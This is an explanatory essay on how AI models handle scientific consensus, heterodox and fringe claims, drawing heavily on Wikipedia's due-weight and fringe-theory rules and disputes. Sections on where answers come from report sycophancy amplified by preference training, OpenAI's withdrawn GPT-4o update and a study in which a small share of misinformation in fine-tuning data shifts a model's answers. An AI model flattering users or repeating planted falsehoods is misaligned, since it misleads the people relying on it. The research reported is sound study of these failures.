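# How Language Models Should Weigh Scientific Consensus Against Minority and Heterodox Claims

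## The task and the two ways to fail at it

An AI assistant is a language model trained to answer people's questions in conversation. Many of those questions concern science, and some concern claims that most researchers in the field reject. The assistant's developers determine, deliberately or not, how closely its answers follow those researchers, how much they tell the user about dissenters, and how confident they sound. Two errors are easy to make. *Dogmatism* is stating a claim with more certainty than the evidence supports, or dismissing dissent without examining it. *False balance* is presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A rule that prevents dogmatism on one question can easily produce false balance on another.

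Suppose a user asks how old the Earth is. The US Geological Survey's *Age of the Earth* gives 4.54 billion years, with an uncertainty of less than 1 per cent, and geologists do not dispute this age.

Another user asks whether ultra-processed food (industrial products such as soft drinks, crisps and many ready meals) causes diabetes. Guasti, Bonaccio and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies that followed adults over time in *Ultra-processed foods, lifestyle management, and cardiovascular diseases*, written for the European Society of Cardiology. In all nine, the people who ate the most ultra-processed food had a higher risk of type 2 diabetes than those who ate the least, by between 13 and 80 per cent. But the evidence on these foods is mostly observational, and people who eat a lot of them differ from other people in many other ways. In *Public health policy should be grounded in established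 evidence that acknowledges uncertainty*, Ibsen, Fridén and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone has shown processing itself to be harmful, apart from the effects of sugar, salt, fat and calories, which a home-made cake may also contain. They were responding to a series in *The Lancet* that had called for public action without waiting for more evidence.

A third user asks what quantum mechanics implies about reality. Specialists don't agree on the answer. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, which drew more than 1,100 replies, mostly from physicists. Of the respondents, 36 per cent favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach that many courses teach. Another 17 per cent preferred "epistemic" accounts, in which the theory describes our knowledge rather than the world, and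 15 per cent chose many worlds, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. Only 24 per cent thought their preferred interpretation was correct.

A fixed policy of repeating the experts works well for the age of the Earth, but for diabetes it leaves open which experts to repeat. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper 1 in the Lancet series on ultra-processed foods*, one nutrition researcher found precautionary action justified, another saw little convincing evidence that such foods are inherently unhealthy, and a third thought the causal claims went somewhat further than the data. On quantum mechanics, the policy would have the assistant give the Copenhagen interpretation, which most respondents did not choose. Its support was lowest, at 20 per cent, among respondents who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations.

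The rule "give both sides" does worse on the age of the Earth, where it would present a young-Earth creationist's view alongside that of the USGS. It comes closer on diabetes but overstates the disagreement, since Ibsen and colleagues themselves think many people would probably benefit from eating less ultra-processed food. On quantum mechanics there are at least six sides, and all of them predict broadly the same experimental results. A user who hears only about their disagreements may conclude that the physics is in doubt.

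### The terms

*Scientific consensus* means broad agreement on a stated claim among the researchers competent to judge it. The claim must be stated because one topic can contain several claims, some much more widely accepted than others. For example, the 2026 review *Ultra-processed food exposure and health outcomes* places the main controversies over these foods in causality, classification and policy, not in whether the associations exist. An assistant can therefore report broad agreement that people who eat a lot of ultra-processed food have more diabetes, and also report that researchers disagree about why.

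A claim that contradicts the consensus of its field is *heterodox*, whatever its merit. A heterodox claim is a *minority view* if some competent researchers defend it in the field's journals. In 1982, when most biologists thought an infectious agent needed genes, Stanley Prusiner argued in *Science* that a protein alone could transmit a disease. The field later accepted his view. A *fringe view*, such as the claim that the Earth is some thousands of years old, has almost no support among competent researchers.

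*Deference* is believing or reporting a claim because experts hold it, as most people have to do on most questions. The alternative is to judge the *first-order evidence*, the data and arguments on the question itself. For the age of the Earth, some of this evidence comes from lead. Uranium decays into lead, so the ratio of two kinds of lead, lead-207 and lead-206, shifts over time. Some minerals in iron meteorites contain no uranium and have therefore kept the ratio with which the Solar System began. Geologists compare that ratio with the one in the Earth's oldest lead ores and calculate how long the change must have taken. Separately, USGS reports that the dating of more than 70 meteorites gives ages between 4.53 and 4.58 billion years. A user who accepts the Earth's age because geologists agree on it, rather than because of this evidence, is deferring.

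*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. If an assistant calls a thousand claims 80 per cent likely, about 800 of them should turn out right. In comments for the Science Media Centre, Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University, gave the kind of graded verdict that calibration requires. He thought it likely that at least some ultra-processed foods raise the risk of some chronic diseases, did not think the evidence showed that all of them do, and saw little sign of an effect on cancer. An observer can check calibration only over many verdicts, each of which must state a degree of confidence.

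False balance usually understates how sure the evidence allows us to be, and dogmatism overstates it. Telling the second user that science has proved that factory processing causes diabetes would be dogmatic, even if later trials confirmed the claim. This risk is real in nutritional epidemiology, which Ibsen and colleagues write has a long history of "confident but mistaken causal claims".

### Where an assistant's answers come from

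Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes textbooks and also writing by people who deny what they say. To study how training handles such contradictions, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave the right solution 59 per cent of the probability. When every error followed one consistent false rule, the right solution got 48.8 per cent, so the model showed no preference for it. The result is only a hint, because these models are tiny compared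 with a commercial assistant and did favour the right solution over one false rule that was constructed differently. Still, a heterodox doctrine with a devoted literature looks more like the consistent rule than like random errors.

A small amount of false text in training can also affect a model's answers to questions that do not mention the subject. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained an existing model on text that included such posts, which made up less than 2 per cent of the total. The model then asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text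 and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how later training shapes ChatGPT's answers. Developers train the model on sample answers, then have it write its own, score these and adjust it to produce answers that score well. The scores reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, but also whether users like it, and users often like to hear that they are right. The resulting tendency to shift answers towards what the user seems to want to hear is called *sycophancy*.

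Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes it worse. Take a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the model's answers that endorse the belief beforehand. In the idealised case where training reaches its optimum, that share changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *m*₁ is the average weight that training gives to answers that endorse the false belief, *m*₀ is the average weight it gives to the others, and *Z* is the average weight over all answers. An answer's weight rises exponentially with its score. For example, with invented average weights of 2 and 1, a model that endorsed the false belief in 20 per cent of its answers would end at 33 per cent, while a model that did so in 1 per cent would end at about 2 per cent. Firm knowledge acquired earlier therefore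 protects a model, and the damage occurs mainly where the model was uncertain. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scoring for an update of its model GPT-4o. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days.

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Some of these documents are used in training. OpenAI scores answers against its Model Spec, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes the "constitution" that shapes Anthropic's assistant Claude. A system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, works without retraining, so edits to it take effect quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used one to warn its assistant Grok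 against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder's account of a *New York Times* analysis, Grok answered on 8 July 2025 that there are "potentially infinite" genders. On 11 July, the day xAI told it not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it answered that there are scientifically only two. New research did not cause the change.

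Finally, many assistants look things up while answering, so their choice of pages also matters. Tian and Rizoiu write that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its voice assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading online sources.

### How an assistant differs from a publication

Newspapers and encyclopedias have faced the same choice between deference and balance for much longer, and Wikipedia has detailed rules about it. Their experience applies only partly, because they publish the same text to all their readers. A scientist who finds a mistake in a newspaper article can write to the editor, and anyone who finds one in Wikipedia can change the page or argue about it publicly with other editors.

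An assistant writes a new answer for each user, and usually nobody else reads it. That user often asked because they could not judge the matter themselves. Two people who word the diabetes question differently, one with worry and one with scorn, may get different answers and never find out. No expert comes across the answer later and objects, and there is no shared text to correct.

Scale makes this worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. A newspaper columnist who favours a fringe theory misleads the readers of one paper, but a similar lean in a model appears in a vast number of separate conversations at once, and each user sees only their own. Repairs spread just as fast, and OpenAI fully withdrew the April update in about 24 hours. But the company had to notice the fault first, and its standard tests before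 release had generally looked good. It released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

Answering readers privately also lets an assistant suit the answer to each one. An encyclopedia must fix one proportion between consensus and dissent for every reader, whereas an assistant can give a schoolchild the age of the Earth in a line and a historian of creationism several pages on how young-Earth writers argue. It may adapt length, vocabulary and emphasis, but it should give both readers the same age for the Earth.

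### The decisions in order

Answering a question of this kind involves seven decisions, and a mistake in an early one usually spoils those that follow.

1. **Find the consensus.** Someone has to establish what the competent researchers agree on, and on exactly which claim. For quantum mechanics the finding may be that they agree on the calculations and disagree on what these describe.

2. **Place the claim.** The user's claim may itself be the consensus, or a minority view, or a fringe view. It may also belong to a *pseudoscience*, a doctrine presented as science that lacks science's reliability or its way of correcting errors.

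3. **Weigh the agreement.** Many studies can share one flaw. McConway points out that numerous studies of ultra-processed food measured people's diets with methods older than the category itself, which dates from 2009. Meteorites and lead ores give geologists separate checks on one another.

4. **Decide whether the model may differ.** A capable model can work through the first-order evidence and come to a conclusion that the experts do not share. Its developers must decide whether it should ever say so, and with what warning.

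5. **Write the answer.** This covers how much room the dissent gets, whether the text names who holds which view, and how it speaks of people who are probably wrong.

6. **Respond to the user who objects.** Giving way is the familiar failure, but a model can also dig in. Of the three models tested in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none retreated into false balance when users voiced scepticism about science, and one used about three times as much language asserting the consensus.

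7. **Test the result.** A test made up only of settled questions would give top marks to a dogmatic assistant, and a test made up only of open ones would flatter an assistant that never commits itself. Some faults escape because nobody tests for them at all: when OpenAI released its April 2025 update, it had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy.

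## Wikipedia's rules for majority, minority and fringe views

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have faced several of these decisions since 2001. They must determine what researchers agree on, classify each dissenting view and decide how much space to give it, often while arguing with someone who holds that view. They have recorded their working answers in policies, which every editor must follow, and guidelines, which allow occasional exceptions.

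The aquatic ape hypothesis can illustrate all of Wikipedia's rules. In 1960 the British marine biologist Alister Hardy proposed in the magazine *New Scientist* that our ancestors had spent part of their evolution wading and diving for food along the shore. He thought this would explain why humans walk upright, have little body hair and carry a layer of fat under the skin. The Welsh television writer Elaine Morgan developed the idea in popular books from 1972 onwards. Most anthropologists reject or ignore it. They have no fossils that show such a phase, and they prefer a separate explanation for each trait.

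Wikipedia has a separate article on the hypothesis and a long article on human evolution. The same rules lead to very different treatment of the hypothesis in the two articles.

### Majority, significant minority, tiny minority

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales (2003) set out the basic test in a message to other editors on 29 September. He sorted views by how many people hold them. If a majority holds a view, editors should easily find it in commonly accepted reference texts. If a significant minority holds it, editors should easily be able to name prominent adherents. A view that only an extremely small minority holds does not belong in Wikipedia, "regardless of whether it is true or not", except perhaps in an ancillary article.

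An earlier message helps to explain that exception. In July, Wales (2003) responded in *Crackpot articles* to an editor's list of three doubtful physics articles. Wales admitted to knowing too little physics to judge them, and gave advice that did not depend on doing so. Wales advised that a known and popular crackpot idea should have an article identifying it as completely rejected by the consensus of leading scientists. An idea that one anonymous crank had made up should be removed, "not for being false, but for failing the test of confirmability".

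An idea can have its own Wikipedia article because it is famous, but it needs support among experts to be included in other articles. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that rules on serious disputes between editors, later took the same position. In *Requests for arbitration/Pseudoscience* (2006), it found by 7 votes to 1 that a theory may be notable for reasons unrelated to its present validity.

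The aquatic ape hypothesis is famous enough for an article. Wales's test makes it less clear how small a minority holds the view, because prominent adherents are easy to name. Hardy was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and the broadcaster David Attenborough has presented sympathetic radio programmes about the idea, but neither was a specialist in human fossils. Wikipedia's current neutrality policy addresses this by considering only a view's prominence in reliable sources, not among editors or the general public. By that measure, the hypothesis is a tiny minority view.

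### Due weight

Editors wrote Wales's formula into the neutrality policy as the rule of *due weight*, which gives views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Under the reliable sources guideline, a paper or book counts as reliable if scholars have vetted it and a reputable peer-reviewed journal or well-regarded academic press has published it.

If the standard textbooks on human evolution gave the aquatic ape hypothesis one page in every 600, strict proportion would allow it 25 words in a 15,000-word article. Editors do not count words like this, but the figure shows roughly what they could justify, a clause at most. In practice, they generally leave the views of tiny minorities out of mainstream articles. The policy's example is the article on the Earth, which does not directly mention modern belief in a flat Earth.

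Editors can give a view too much weight through placement, pictures, links or categories, as well as through length. For example, a painting of apes wading in a lagoon at the top of the article on human evolution would break the rule even if the text never mentioned Hardy's aquatic ape hypothesis.

The aquatic ape hypothesis can have thousands of words in its own article. Editors may set out Hardy's and Morgan's arguments in detail, but they must make clear which parts describe the minority view and explain the majority view well enough for a reader to see how the two differ. An article on the flat Earth can explain the majority view in a line and move on to the history, since the idea has few modern proponents. The aquatic ape hypothesis sounds plausible to many people, so its article needs more of the mainstream account. For instance, editors should explain that anthropologists usually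 connect the loss of body hair with sweating and keeping cool, and that some aquatic mammals, such as otters and seals, have fur. A "Criticism" section at the end may be a poor place for the mainstream account, because readers could take everything above it as undisputed.

Under the policy's clause against false balance, editors also do not have to present every minority view or extraordinary claim as if it were as valid as accepted scholarship. The policy's example is a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a programme of extermination and David Irving disputes this. Both halves of the sentence are accurate, but naming one person on each side makes the dispute look even. A sentence in which Morgan thinks upright walking began in water and one anthropologist disagrees would mislead in the same way.

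When reputable sources contradict each other and are about equally prominent, editors describe both positions, preferably from a source that surveys the disagreement without taking part in it. For example, anthropologists disagree about why our ancestors began to walk upright. Some think it helped them carry food, some that it helped them feed from branches, and some that it saved energy over long distances. The article on human evolution should present these as rival hypotheses. The disagreement doesn't strengthen the case for including the aquatic ape hypothesis alongside them, because an open question is not evidence for every proposed answer.

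### What editors may state as fact

Editors state uncontested facts in "Wikipedia's voice", meaning without attributing them to anyone. They attribute opinions to the people who hold them. If reliable sources seriously contradict one another on a matter of fact, editors treat the conflicting statements as opinions too.

In the article on the aquatic ape hypothesis, an editor can write in Wikipedia's voice that humans have much finer body hair than chimpanzees. But the editor should write that "Hardy suggested" our ancestors lost their hair because they spent time in water. The policy discourages "claimed" here because it can imply that the speaker shouldn't be believed.

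Attribution can also mislead. Reliable sources do not seriously contest that humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor, though creationists deny it. Writing that "most biologists believe" this makes a fact look like an opinion. In the policy's own example, editors should write that the sky is blue, not that some source believes it is.

A flat statement that no aquatic phase ever happened is harder to justify. Anthropologists who reject the hypothesis mostly do so because they see no good evidence for it, not because they have shown it to be false. The article should report that they see no good evidence. Stating that the hypothesis is false would be dogmatic, even though it is very probably wrong.

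### Writing that experts agree

Under Wikipedia's sourcing rules, an editor who wants to write that most anthropologists reject the hypothesis needs a source whose author says so directly, usually a review article or textbook. Five papers by five critics are not enough, because the editor would be inferring the opinion of a whole field from a few papers the editor had picked. Without such a source, the editor can only report what named people have written. For example, the anthropologist John Langdon argued in a 1997 critique in the *Journal of Human Evolution* that a single cause for so many human traits looks like a simple explanation but is not one.

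This requirement can conflict with the clause against false balance. Scientists often don't bother to write about fringe ideas, so some pseudoscientific ideas attract no serious criticism, as Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noted in 2006. An editor who finds no source on the consensus, and so sets Langdon against Morgan by name, writes the one-against-one sentence that the policy warns about.

Wikipedia's fringe theories guideline says that if an idea's supporters publish mainly outside scholarly journals, editors may also cite criticism published outside them, such as a scientist's magazine article. This gives editors more critics to cite, but they still lack a source that describes the field as a whole.

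Wikipedia's rules don't allow editors to write "most scientists agree" without a source. Developers could hold an assistant to the same standard. A language model can easily generate that phrase from general patterns in its training text, without relying on any particular source.

### Extraordinary claims and medical claims

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims. Editors are expected to be wary of claims such as an apparently important finding that no mainstream source has covered, or one that would overturn the prevailing view in a science.

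Editors must meet the higher sourcing standard when they assert a claim, but not when they report who made it. One good source is enough to write that Hardy proposed in 1960 that our ancestors lived partly in water. An editor would need several strong sources to state as fact that they did, and one new paper in a respected journal would not be enough.

In 2006, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee voted 8 to 0 to add a condition that editors should present an idea as a scientific theory only if reputable textbooks or peer-reviewed journals have set it out. Hardy's magazine article and Morgan's popular books on the aquatic ape hypothesis would not meet this condition on their own. A few later supporters of the hypothesis have published in journals, but its best-known texts are evidence of little beyond what Hardy and Morgan thought.

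Wikipedia has a stricter guideline for medical statements. Editors rely on systematic reviews, medical textbooks and the recommendations of national or international expert bodies. They prefer reviews from roughly the last five years and generally exclude single studies, including clinical trials. On ultra-processed food, for example, an editor could cite the review by Guasti and colleagues, but not usually any one of the nine studies it covers.

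This guideline applies to medical statements in any article. If a supporter of the aquatic ape hypothesis added to its article that pregnant women should eat more shellfish because the human brain evolved on the shore, that advice would need a medical source, since even excellent sources on evolution would not support it.

### When a fringe idea may appear in a mainstream article

The same supporter may ask for a sentence in the article on human evolution, or at least a link. The fringe theories guideline allows a mention only if independent reliable sources connect the two subjects in a serious and prominent way. Morgan's books connect them throughout but are not independent. A standard textbook that discussed the hypothesis at some length would count, but a passing joke in a lecture would not. Even with such a source, editors can still decide that a mention would give the idea too much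 weight.

In 2006, editors who made statements to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee disagreed about whether mainstream articles should link to articles on fringe ideas. One wanted every notable fringe idea to be linked from the most specific relevant mainstream article. For the aquatic ape hypothesis, that would be an article on upright walking. Another replied that articles on minor subjects should link to general articles, but that general articles need not link back.

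The restriction applies to the hypothesis itself, not to every fact that suits its supporters. In 2007 Curtis Marean and colleagues reported that people at Pinnacle Point in South Africa were eating shellfish about 164,000 years ago. An editor can add that finding to the article on human evolution without mentioning Hardy or Morgan.

For an assistant, the user's question plays the role of the article's topic. A user who asks about the aquatic ape hypothesis should get Hardy's full argument and the reasons anthropologists reject it. A user who asks why humans walk upright needs the explanations that anthropologists debate, and the assistant has no more reason to bring up the aquatic ape hypothesis than editors have to include it in the article on human evolution.

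### The four grades

The rules so far depend on how much support a view has. Editors decide separately whether to call a view pseudoscience, using four grades that Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee set out in 2006. The committee was ruling on a dispute over how cosmology articles should describe alternatives to the Big Bang. Editors later added the grades to the fringe theories guideline.

| Grade | Ideas it covers | Example | What editors may do | Vote |
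|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pseudoscience | Ideas that purport to be scientific but are obviously bogus | Perpetual motion machines | Call the idea pseudoscience, and categorise it as such, without further justification | 7–1 |
| Generally considered pseudoscience | Ideas with a following that scientists generally consider pseudoscience | Astrology | Report that judgement and use the category | 8–0 |
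| Questionable science | Ideas with a substantial following that some critics call pseudoscience | Psychoanalysis | Report the criticism, but generally not apply the label | 8–0 |
| Alternative theoretical formulations | Ideas with a following among scientists | Continental drift, before geologists accepted it | Treat the idea as part of science and not as pseudoscience | 7–1 |

The Committee gave astrology and psychoanalysis as examples, and the other two examples come from the guideline. Astrology and psychoanalysis both have many followers. They differ because scientists in general regard astrology as pseudoscience, whereas only some critics say the same of psychoanalysis.

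Editors may label a view pseudoscience without a source only if it is obviously pseudoscience. This exemption is practical, because physicists are unlikely to publish a refutation of each new perpetual motion machine. But it leaves editors to decide what is obvious. Martin (2021), in *Policing orthodoxy on Wikipedia*, examined entries on subjects including fluoridation, vaccination and the origin of AIDS, and found derogatory labels for heterodox views and categories that editors had set up without reference to reliable sources. If editors count any view that strikes them as absurd as obvious pseudoscience, they can use the label without a source in the cases where one is most needed.

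The aquatic ape hypothesis is hard to classify. A wading ape would violate no law of nature, so the hypothesis is not obvious pseudoscience, but it has too few supporters among anthropologists to be an alternative theoretical formulation. If an editor finds a good source reporting that anthropologists generally consider it pseudoscience, the article can say so and be placed in the pseudoscience category, as the article on astrology is. If the editor finds only individual critics who call it pseudoscience, the hypothesis belongs with psychoanalysis under questionable science, and the article should attribute the label to those critics without adopting it. Evidence that anthropologists reject the hypothesis is not enough to justify the label, because scientists reject many ideas that they would never call pseudoscience.

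### The objection that the rules track publication

These rules all depend on published scholarship, which is sometimes wrong even when scholars agree. Textbooks said that human cells have 48 chromosomes until 1956, when Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan reported 46. An editor following Wikipedia's rules in 1950 would have stated 48 as fact and removed 46 as unsourced.

The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse ran into this problem when he tried to correct Wikipedia's article on the Haymarket affair, the trial of left-wing radicals over a bomb attack on Chicago police in 1886. Other editors repeatedly undid his corrections, according to The Signpost (2012), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Seton Hall University's *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?* reports that even his own book from a reputable academic press made little difference, because it was still one historian's view against the majority's. One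 editor said that if 99 historians thought the sky was green in 1880 and one thought it was blue, Wikipedia would mention blue only as a minority view. Editors seriously discussed and changed the article only after Messer-Kruse published a complaint in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*.

The rules were only partly to blame for this. Once the book was out, due weight allowed editors to report its findings under Messer-Kruse's name, but not to replace the majority's account, however good the book's evidence was.

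Eric Lerner, a physicist whose own cosmological theory was among those in dispute in the 2006 case, gave the arbitrators another example of the objection, writing that continental drift was a minority view for 30 years and was right. Wikipedia's rules would still have required editors to describe drift at some length by the 1940s, because it had well-known defenders such as Alexander du Toit and Arthur Holmes, and Holmes discussed it in a geology textbook. But editors would also have written, correctly, that most geologists rejected it, and many readers would have concluded that the continents do not move.

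Under Wikipedia's policy, someone who can prove a theory that few or none believe should first publish the proof elsewhere, and editors may include it once reliable sources have discussed it. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee agreed by 8 votes to 0 that Wikipedia is not the place for predictions about the next paradigm shift. This means that articles will lag behind discoveries, but it also keeps out the much larger number of claims from people who are mistakenly sure they have discovered something. Lerner also accepted that many minority views in science eventually die away.

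Sanger objects instead that the rules now favour the majority too openly. In *Nature Agreed to Publish My Wikipedia Letter—Then Ghosted Me*, Sanger points out that the fuller neutrality policy of 2001–2, which Sanger wrote, did not mention "undue weight" or "false balance". Its purpose was to lay out a debate fairly without picking winners, and Sanger thinks the later wording reversed that purpose. The policy did change, though editors began changing it as early as 2003. In the article on the aquatic ape hypothesis, the change makes less difference than Sanger implies, because editors can still set out both cases at length. It matters much more in the article on human evolution, where a reader may never learn that the debate exists.

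Waiting for publication makes most sense when the writer cannot judge the evidence. Wikipedia's editors are mostly anonymous, and the Committee noted in 2006 that experts had never had a special role among them. It thought editors should defer somewhat to experts in academically demanding subjects, but even experts had to cite sources. Readers have little reason to trust such an editor's own judgment over the journals. The case for waiting is weaker for a model that can check a proof line by line and show the reader each step.

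## What Wikipedia's disputes over fringe views show

Editors who accept the same rules can still disagree about how to apply them to a particular article. They settle most of these disagreements themselves, on the article's discussion page or in a *request for comment*, an open debate that an uninvolved editor closes by summarising the outcome. If a dispute goes to the Arbitration Committee, the arbitrators formally rule on how the editors behaved, not on what the article should say. A ban therefore doesn't mean the editor was wrong about the science, although it does affect content indirectly by changing who writes it.

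### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a table-top cell, with a palladium electrode in heavy water, had given off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They attributed the heat to nuclear fusion at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed, and physicists largely dropped the subject, but a small group of researchers kept reporting excess heat. Wikipedia's editors argued over how much space those later reports deserved and whether to allow links to an online library of them run by supporters.

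Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee barred one supporter of cold fusion from the subject in December 2008, but the dispute continued. In *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Cold fusion 2* (2009), the Committee considered a feud between two editors, Abd and William Connolley. Abd, by his own account, had spent five months studying the literature. Connolley was an administrator, an editor who can lock pages and block accounts. He had changed the cold fusion article while it was locked to ordinary editors, with the comment "Lets wind everyone up", and had then banned Abd and one of Abd's opponents from the page. When Abd adjusted a citation and immediately undid the change because of the ban, Connolley blocked him for a day.

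The arbitrator who framed the case limited it to editors' behaviour. The Committee found by 8 votes to 2 that Abd had edited the article tendentiously, and banned him from Wikipedia for three months by 8 to 1. It also voted 7 to 3 to remove Connolley's administrator powers because he had used them in disputes he was involved in. None of these votes determined how much space the reports of excess heat should get.

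Later experiments have not supported Fleischmann and Pons's claim of cold fusion. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported in *Nature* that several years of work had produced no sign of it. In 2025 some of the same researchers produced fusion by firing a beam of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at palladium, and loading the metal with extra deuterium raised the fusion rate by about 15 per cent. But the device used far more energy than it released.

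### Homeopathy and acupuncture

Homeopaths treat illness with substances diluted so heavily that often none of the original remains. In 2008 the dispute over Wikipedia's homeopathy articles centred on Dana Ullman, a prominent promoter of the practice who edited under his own name. Ullman wanted editors to cite a 1987 study of a homeopathic arsenic preparation. A toxicology journal had published it, the journal's editor had written in its support, and a 1994 review had included it. His opponents cited the same review, in which the reviewers had found too few sound, independently repeated studies to draw any definite conclusion. Ullman's source was real and peer-reviewed, but he was asking editors to give it more weight than the reviewers had given to the whole body of such studies.

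In *Requests for arbitration/Homeopathy* (2008), Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee found that Ullman had used Wikipedia for advocacy and voted 9 to 0 to ban him for a year. It also agreed, 10 to 0, that exceptional claims require exceptional sources. That principle disadvantages homeopathy's supporters, but it is not a finding about homeopathy.

Editors chose the wording of Wikipedia's homeopathy article themselves, and it became more firmly critical over the years. Early versions contrasted advocates' claims with critics' claims. According to Skepchick's *Study*, a blogger's summary of the changes, editors wrote in 2013 that "the scientific community regards homeopathy as a sham", and in 2015 simply that "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience". Also in 2015, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council concluded that there was no reliable evidence that homeopathy was effective for any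 health condition.

Acupuncture is a harder case because it combines a theory with a treatment. In the traditional theory, needles correct the flow of a vital energy called qi along channels in the body. Anatomists have found neither the energy nor the channels, but the needles might still relieve pain for some other reason. In 2018 Andrew Vickers and colleagues pooled data on about 20,000 patients and found that acupuncture relieved chronic pain slightly better than sham acupuncture. Editors have called acupuncture a pseudoscience in Wikipedia's voice. That label is well supported for the theory of qi, but less so if readers take it to mean that nobody gets any relief.

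In 2014 a professional association for "energy psychology", whose practitioners have patients tap on acupuncture points, organised a petition asking Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, for policies friendlier to holistic medicine, and thousands of people signed it. Wales replied that Wikipedia would cover such work appropriately once its supporters had published replicable evidence in respectable journals, and that it would not treat "the work of lunatic charlatans" as the equivalent of scientific discourse. The first half of his answer is a fair summary of the sourcing rules. The rules don't call for the insult, and the petitioners could not learn from it which of their claims had failed or why.

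### Climate change

In November 2009 someone published thousands of emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. People who doubted that human emissions were the main cause of global warming said the emails showed scientists manipulating data. This worsened a dispute among Wikipedia editors that was already several years old. They fought over whether to title the new article "Climategate" or to call the affair a hacking incident, over the biographies of prominent sceptics, and over which blogs they could cite.

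The Committee closed its case in October 2010 by barring a number of editors on both sides from the subject, including Connolley. He had worked as a climate modeller at the British Antarctic Survey and had mostly defended the consensus, so the Committee removed someone who knew the science much better than most of the people he argued with. It didn't rule on the cause of the warming, and editors went on reporting the consensus.

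Later evidence strengthened that consensus. Several inquiries in 2010 found no fraud in the emails. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the temperature records, rebuilt them with his own team and concluded in 2012 that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on the warming unequivocal.

### Genetically modified food

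The dispute over genetically modified (GM) food was partly about whether a consensus existed. Most large scientific bodies that had looked at the question considered the GM foods on sale no riskier than other food. But in 2015, about 300 researchers and others signed a published statement that there was no scientific consensus on GM food safety. Some editors wanted Wikipedia to report a consensus that GM food was safe. Others thought the statement was enough reason not to.

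In December 2015 the Committee barred editors in both camps from the subject for their conduct, but the wording remained unsettled until the summer of 2016, when editors chose among many rival drafts in a request for comment. The version they adopted reports a scientific consensus that currently available food from GM crops poses no greater risk to human health than conventional food, but that each new GM food needs testing before its introduction. The next sentence adds that the public is much less likely than scientists to see GM food as safe.

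The editors chose narrow wording that covers foods already on sale, compares them with ordinary food instead of calling them safe outright, and leaves out the effects of GM crops on farmland and farmers' incomes, where researchers disagree more. A critic of GM crops could accept the sentence and still oppose the crops. The US National Academies had reached much the same view of the health risks in May 2016, after a committee examined hundreds of studies. Two publicly funded projects in Europe later fed GM maize to rats for three months to two years, partly to check an earlier report of tumours, and found no harm.

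### The origin of COVID-19

Editors had the most trouble with the origin of COVID-19, on which evidence was still coming in. In early 2020 many virologists argued that the virus had passed to humans from an animal, and some publicly condemned suggestions of any other origin as conspiracy theories. Some people claimed that China had built the virus as a weapon, while others thought that researchers in Wuhan had accidentally released a virus they had collected or modified. Wikipedia's editors largely treated both ideas as misinformation that year.

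In early 2021 editors debated whether a laboratory leak was a conspiracy theory or a minority scientific view, but did not reach agreement. They did agree to keep calling the bioweapon claim a conspiracy theory. That May they decided that the strict sourcing guideline for medicine did not generally cover the origin of a disease, though it still applied to biomedical details such as genome sequences. The articles could then use good journalism on subjects such as the safety record of Wuhan's laboratories, which no medical review would have covered. Also in 2021, the Committee authorised administrators to sanction disruptive editors across the whole subject of COVID-19.

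Evidence since then has mostly favoured an animal origin, without proving it. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues showed that the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan, and in 2024 another team reported genetic traces of raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals in swabs from the stalls where the virus had been found. By then nobody had identified an infected animal from the market. In a survey of 168 specialists that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, respondents gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent. The CIA said in January 2025 that it leaned towards a research-related origin, with low confidence. That June the World Health Organization's expert group judged that the available evidence pointed towards an animal source, but could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the information the group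 needed.

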